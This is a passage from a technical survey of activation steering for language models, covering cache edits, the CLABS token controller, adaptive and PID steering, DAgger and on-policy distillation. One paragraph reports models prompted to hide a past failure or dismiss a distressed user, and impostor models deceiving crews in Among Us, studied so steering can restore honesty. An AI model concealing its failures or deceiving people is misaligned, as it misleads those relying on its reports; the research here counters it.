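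The answer-format tasks are the most informative about free generation because the model writes its whole solution between the steering and the line that steering should change. Once the model has written "Sorry", that word can keep it refusing, but the text of a solution gives fewer clues about whether the answer will be in a box. Much of the effect may therefore come from the altered cache entry at the last prompt token. The model could also adopt a plainer style from the start, and the text it has already written would then influence the final line. Recomputing the cache without the vector, just before the model writes the final line, would help to separate these explanations.

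Stronger steering can partly make up for a shorter duration. Let $a_i$ be the unnormalised attention weight on position $i$. If full steering adds a vector at strength $\lambda$ to the positions in a set $\mathcal{S}$, Zhu and Zhu's matching strength for steering position $j$ alone is

$$\alpha^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}} a_i}{a_j}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the chosen position has weight 2 and all the steered positions together have weight 30, the single position needs a strength of $0.1 \times 30/2 = 1.5$. This strength reproduces the combined change in the values exactly if the attention weights stay the same. In OLMo 3 7B, the formula gave the closest average match to steering 128 tokens among the strengths tested. But the ratio of the total weight to the chosen position's weight changes as the response grows, so no single strength can match full steering throughout. A perfect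 match might also reproduce the side effects of full steering, so Zhu and Zhu chose strengths based on the model's behaviour instead.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors to act on a few prompt tokens. They learned each vector's strength and direction together by gradient descent, so the strength does not need tuning for each concept afterwards. On AxBench, these vectors outperformed traditional ones that act on both the prompt and the response. Bao and colleagues trained on supplied answers, a method that had given earlier researchers poor results when the strength was fixed at 1. Teacher-forced training can therefore produce a vector that works in generation, at least for answers as short as AxBench's. The vectors could also remain effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B.

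### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues also intervened only before generation, but they changed cached keys and values directly to make models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts in which one prompt's worked examples included reasoning and the other's gave only the answers. They recorded the keys and values at each prompt's last token and averaged the differences between the two prompts across all pairs. For a new question, they let the model process the prompt, added these averages to one token's cached keys and values in every layer, and let the model generate as usual.

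The edit had a lasting effect on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens, compared with 175 when a prompt asked the model to think step by step. Accuracy improved less consistently. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, no model changed by more than 1.4 points with greedy decoding, and five of six did slightly worse with sampling. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gained 7.4 points on a selection of harder math problems.

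Editing the cache once takes almost no extra time. At a batch size of 1, the model needed about 10 milliseconds per token with or without the edit, compared with about 15 for activation steering. Belitsky and colleagues also argue that the edit cannot build up, because the cached entries of past tokens stay fixed. This is true of the edited entry, but later tokens attend to it, so their altered states enter the cache and the words generated from those states become part of the prefix. A one-time edit therefore avoids the repeated intervention of activation steering but still allows feedback from generated text.

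### Choosing which tokens to steer

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues fix the share of tokens they may steer and ask which ones to choose. Their simpler rule steers a token if its alignment with the wanted behaviour is below a threshold. Their main method, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It is a proportional–integral controller, meaning that it responds both to the current error and to a running average of past errors. At each token, it works as follows:

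1. Read the alignment $\hat{s}_t$, with the sign chosen so that higher values mean more of the wanted behaviour.
2. Subtract this from the target level of 0.75 standard deviations to get the error, $e_t = 0.75 - \hat{s}_t$.
3. Update the running average, $\bar{e}_t = 0.8\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$.
4. Compute the steering probability $p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$, with $\kappa_p = 1.0$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$, and limit it to the range from 0 to 1.
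5. Add the vector with probability $p_t$, and generate the next token.

The researchers set the constant $p_0$ on separate examples so that the controller uses the intended budget. They do this with steering on, because steering one token changes the alignment of later tokens.

Suppose $p_0$ is 0 and the current error is 0.5. If recent errors also average 0.5, the steering probability is 0.6. If they average −0.5, because recent text was ahead of the target, the probability is 0.4. The average covers roughly the last five tokens, so CLABS responds to drift over a few words, not over the whole response.

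Under the linear response model, where $\phi$ is the persistence of alignment and $g$ the effect of steering one token, the controller is stable if

$$0 \le a < 1, \qquad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\gamma)(1+a)}{\gamma}, \qquad a = \phi - g\kappa_p$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the newest error in the running average, which is 0.2 in the experiments. The first condition keeps the response to the current error from overshooting, and the second limits the response to past errors. With the earlier example values of 0.9 for $\phi$ and 0.2 for $g$, $a$ is 0.7 and $g\kappa_i$ is 0.04, far below its limit of 15.3. The average alignment then settles at a fixed level and its variance stays bounded.

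Alignment can stabilize below the target. With the same values, and with baseline alignment and $p_0$ both set to 0, the average error settles at 0.22, so alignment reaches 0.53 instead of the target of 0.75. Without the running average, the error would be 0.25. The running average cannot remove the error completely, because old errors fade from it.

The proof also assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, which may often be false. At these settings, a one-standard-deviation change in alignment moves the probability across its entire range. If alignment is normally distributed with its usual spread, the formula would give a value between 0 and 1 for at most about 38% of tokens. The theorem therefore shows that the basic feedback rule is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller is stable in normal use, and it doesn't address text quality.

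The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the smallest budgets, the two alignment-based rules changed behaviour two to three times as much as random choice or rules based on the model's uncertainty. The gap narrowed at larger budgets, where CLABS changed emotional tone almost as much as full steering did. The next table shows how steering affected the fluency of answers to everyday instructions. CLABS and the random rule steered half of the tokens. Each cell gives perplexity, followed by the measure of repeated three-token sequences.

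| Model and aim | No steering | Full steering | Random half | CLABS half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 23.0 / 0.01 | 41.2 / 0.09 | 30.2 / 0.04 | 23.9 / 0.01 |
| Gemma, more fear | 23.0 / 0.01 | 48.6 / 0.12 | 33.1 / 0.05 | 25.4 / 0.02 |
| Llama, less toxicity | 21.4 / 0.01 | 36.9 / 0.08 | 27.8 / 0.04 | 22.3 / 0.01 |
| Llama, more sadness | 21.4 / 0.01 | 40.3 / 0.10 | 30.2 / 0.05 | 23.6 / 0.02 |

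Steering fewer tokens removed more than half of the rise in perplexity, and choosing those tokens well removed most of the remaining rise. All versions used a penalty on repeated words, so full steering might look worse without it. The researchers measured behaviour and fluency on different prompts, so the table does not show how much fluency each answer lost for the control it gained. Judge models also preferred the unsteered answers to the fearful and sad ones from CLABS.

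Most of CLABS's benefit seems to come from reading the current token. In a test with half of the tokens steered, random steering reduced toxicity by 0.12, a controller without the running average by 0.21, and full CLABS by 0.24, with standard deviations of 0.02 across runs. The responses had at most 64 tokens, so the test can't show whether the running average matters more in long responses. CLABS needs no extra runs of the model and adds negligible computation, but it depends on a sparse autoencoder to build the steering direction.

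### Adapting the strength to each activation

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that vary how far they move each activation. Like activation capping, both act only when an activation's projection onto the steering direction is below a threshold. One moves the projection to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold, so an activation just below the threshold barely moves. The table uses an invented example, with a threshold of 0 and a target of 2, to compare both methods with an ordinary vector that always adds 2.

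| Projection before steering | Ordinary vector | Fixed target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide a past failure or to dismiss a distressed user. All three kinds of steering largely restored honesty and compassion. The ordinary vector lowered Llama's scores on all three capability tests, and the mirror method preserved them best. The fixed-target method did harm when steering Llama towards honesty, because many neutral tokens were near or below the threshold and it moves such tokens much further than the mirror method does (second row of the table).

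Herbster and colleagues also tested longer conversations in which an unsteered copy of the model played the user, so the user could react to the steered replies, unlike in a replay of fixed messages. They ran 20 conversations of five turns about honesty and 40 of ten turns about compassion. All three methods kept the wanted trait throughout. But with the ordinary vector, coherence declined over the ten compassion turns and the model repeated itself more, both within and across turns. The mirror method caused the least repetition, and in the honesty conversations the model repeated itself about as much as an unsteered, honest model. The unsteered model is a useful baseline because repetition rises as a conversation gets longer even without steering.

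In the game Among Us, where two impostors must deceive the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The effect held in an interactive setting, although win rates alone can't separate the effect of honesty from that of worse play in general.

### Feedback across layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use a more complete controller, but its steps are layers and not tokens. They measure the average difference $r_k$ at layer $k$ between activations for wanted and unwanted examples. With three constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, that layer's steering vector is

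$$v_k = c_1 r_k + c_2\,(r_0 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + c_3\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller has three terms. The first corrects the current difference, the second responds to differences left over from earlier layers, and the third dampens overshooting. Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods use only the first term, which can leave a constant error. The second term removes the part of this error that steering can reach, under conditions that limit how much the layers and the controller amplify a difference.

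PID steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. The best competing method reached 0.68% in Gemma and 1.21% in Llama, but the difference between the methods in Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs. PID steering also reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. The perplexity of the generated text, as scored by another model, rose from 6.68 to 7.02 for Gemma and from 5.68 to 6.08 for Llama.

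The researchers compute the vectors from example prompts before generation begins, so the sum over layers does not respond if the model later starts to drift or repeat itself. The guarantee therefore covers errors that pass upwards through the network but does not address how errors spread along the text. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that one could combine the two approaches, using a controller over tokens to set when to steer and a controller over layers to set the strength.

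### Training on states the learner visits

Another remedy is to teach the model what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, first trains a learner to imitate an expert's runs (behaviour cloning). The learner then acts on its own while the expert records what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. DAgger adds these states and answers to the existing data, trains a new learner on all of it, and repeats. In early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that a poor learner does not spend all its time in irrelevant states. At the end, DAgger keeps the learner that performs best on a separate test.

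If a learner does badly in some new kind of state, those states enter the training data for the next round. Ross and colleagues prove that this cannot go on indefinitely. Averaged over many rounds, the learners do almost as well on the states they visit as the best single policy could do on all of those states together. At least one learner must therefore do well on its own states. With enough rounds, roughly in proportion to $uT$, one learner satisfies

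$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

This is the earlier linear bound on total cost, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add. The new term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could reach on the states collected over $N$ rounds. If this error is 0.001, $T$ is 1,000 and $u$ is 10, the main term is 10, compared with 1,000 in the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning. The guarantee is weak if no available policy can copy the expert in those states. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, but a transformer's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

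Asking an expert about every state usually takes a lot of work, but for some tasks the answers are already known. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that searches for several documents in turn. A wrong document stays in the search query and can affect every later step. Because the researchers know which documents are relevant, they can label any state the system reaches, including those after a mistake.

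### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, used earlier with a steered teacher, is the counterpart of DAgger for language models. The teacher replaces the expert and supplies targets at every prefix the student has visited, as *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes. It can give a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than a single recommended action.

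*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a common form of the training objective, the KL divergence from the student $S$ to the teacher $T$:

$$D(S \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\log\frac{S(y)}{T(y)}\right]$$

The student's distribution is the first argument of the divergence, so by the chain rule, lowering the sum of the per-token divergences on prefixes the student generates also lowers the divergence between the two models' complete responses. The objective heavily penalises responses that the teacher would rarely write, but it does little to teach the student good responses that it never produces.

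Training on the teacher's text can also work. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that a per-token difference of at most $\epsilon$ on the teacher's prefixes can grow to the order of $L^2\epsilon$ over a response of $L$ tokens. But the same separation argument shows that the total variation distance between the models' distributions over whole responses is at most $L\epsilon$. The square appears only if one counts every bad step after the models separate. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and 1,000 tokens, the probability that a response has any given property differs between the models by at most 10 percentage points.

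In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned training on the teachers' text combined the skills of several teachers in one student about as well as on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text. The paper also cites work in which a student that started from the same base model as its teacher matched the teacher without any clear benefit from on-policy training. Training on the student's own text helps most when the student cannot follow the teacher closely enough, and less when it already makes few errors on the teacher's text.

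On-policy distillation takes more compute because the student has to generate new responses throughout training and the teacher has to score them. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce exposure bias without this sampling. Comparing full predictions can also use too much memory, because it requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. For a response of 4,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 600 million numbers per model.

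The steered teacher described earlier, whose student scored 71.9% without steering, shows how distillation can replace an intervention during generation. The same loop could also train the steering vector. Researchers would let the model generate with the vector in place, compute the predictions of an unsteered copy with a suitable prompt at each prefix, and adjust the vector to bring the steered model's predictions closer to the copy's. The training data would then include the unusual text that steering produces.

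### Were the tests long enough?

Testing a remedy for compounding errors requires outputs long enough for errors to compound. The last column of the table below assumes, as in the earlier example, a 0.1% error rate per token with no recovery. It gives the average share of tokens at or after the first error in an output of the stated length.

| Remedy and test | Length of output | Share affected in the example |
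|---|---|---|
| CLABS, change in behaviour | up to 128 tokens | 6% |
| CLABS, fluency and repetition | up to 256 tokens | 12% |
| Cache steering, reasoning | 225–329 tokens on average | 10–15% |
| Prefix Steering, refusals and tone | up to 512 tokens | 22% |
| Prefix Steering, mathematics | up to 4,096 tokens | 76% |
| Distilled student, competition mathematics | up to 38,912 tokens | 97% |

Most of these lengths are upper limits, so many answers may have been much shorter. Of the tests in the table, only the mathematics tests of Prefix Steering and the distilled student allow enough text for a persistent error to affect most of an answer. Both also check the final answer, which depends on the earlier text. But Prefix Steering stops applying its vector before the final answer, and the distilled student runs without one, so neither test shows that continued steering can be safe over thousands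 of tokens.

The ten-turn conversations are better evidence about steering that stays on, because coherence declined over time under the ordinary vector but not under the two adaptive methods. The CLABS results show that full steering can damage text within 256 tokens and that better timing prevents much of this damage, but not whether the remaining damage stays small in longer text. The PID steering results are only averages over whole outputs, so they can't show whether damage builds up, however long the outputs are.

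Short steering should also be tested on harder tasks. The answer-format tasks require one change at the end, and the model can prepare for it from the beginning. An agent may need to stay polite or cautious through many tool results and user requests that arrive after steering stops. Zhu and Zhu likewise call for longer generations and tasks that require control at several stages. Comparing one-token steering, CLABS and the mirror method with the same vector on such a task would show whether early steering is enough or the model needs correction along the way.
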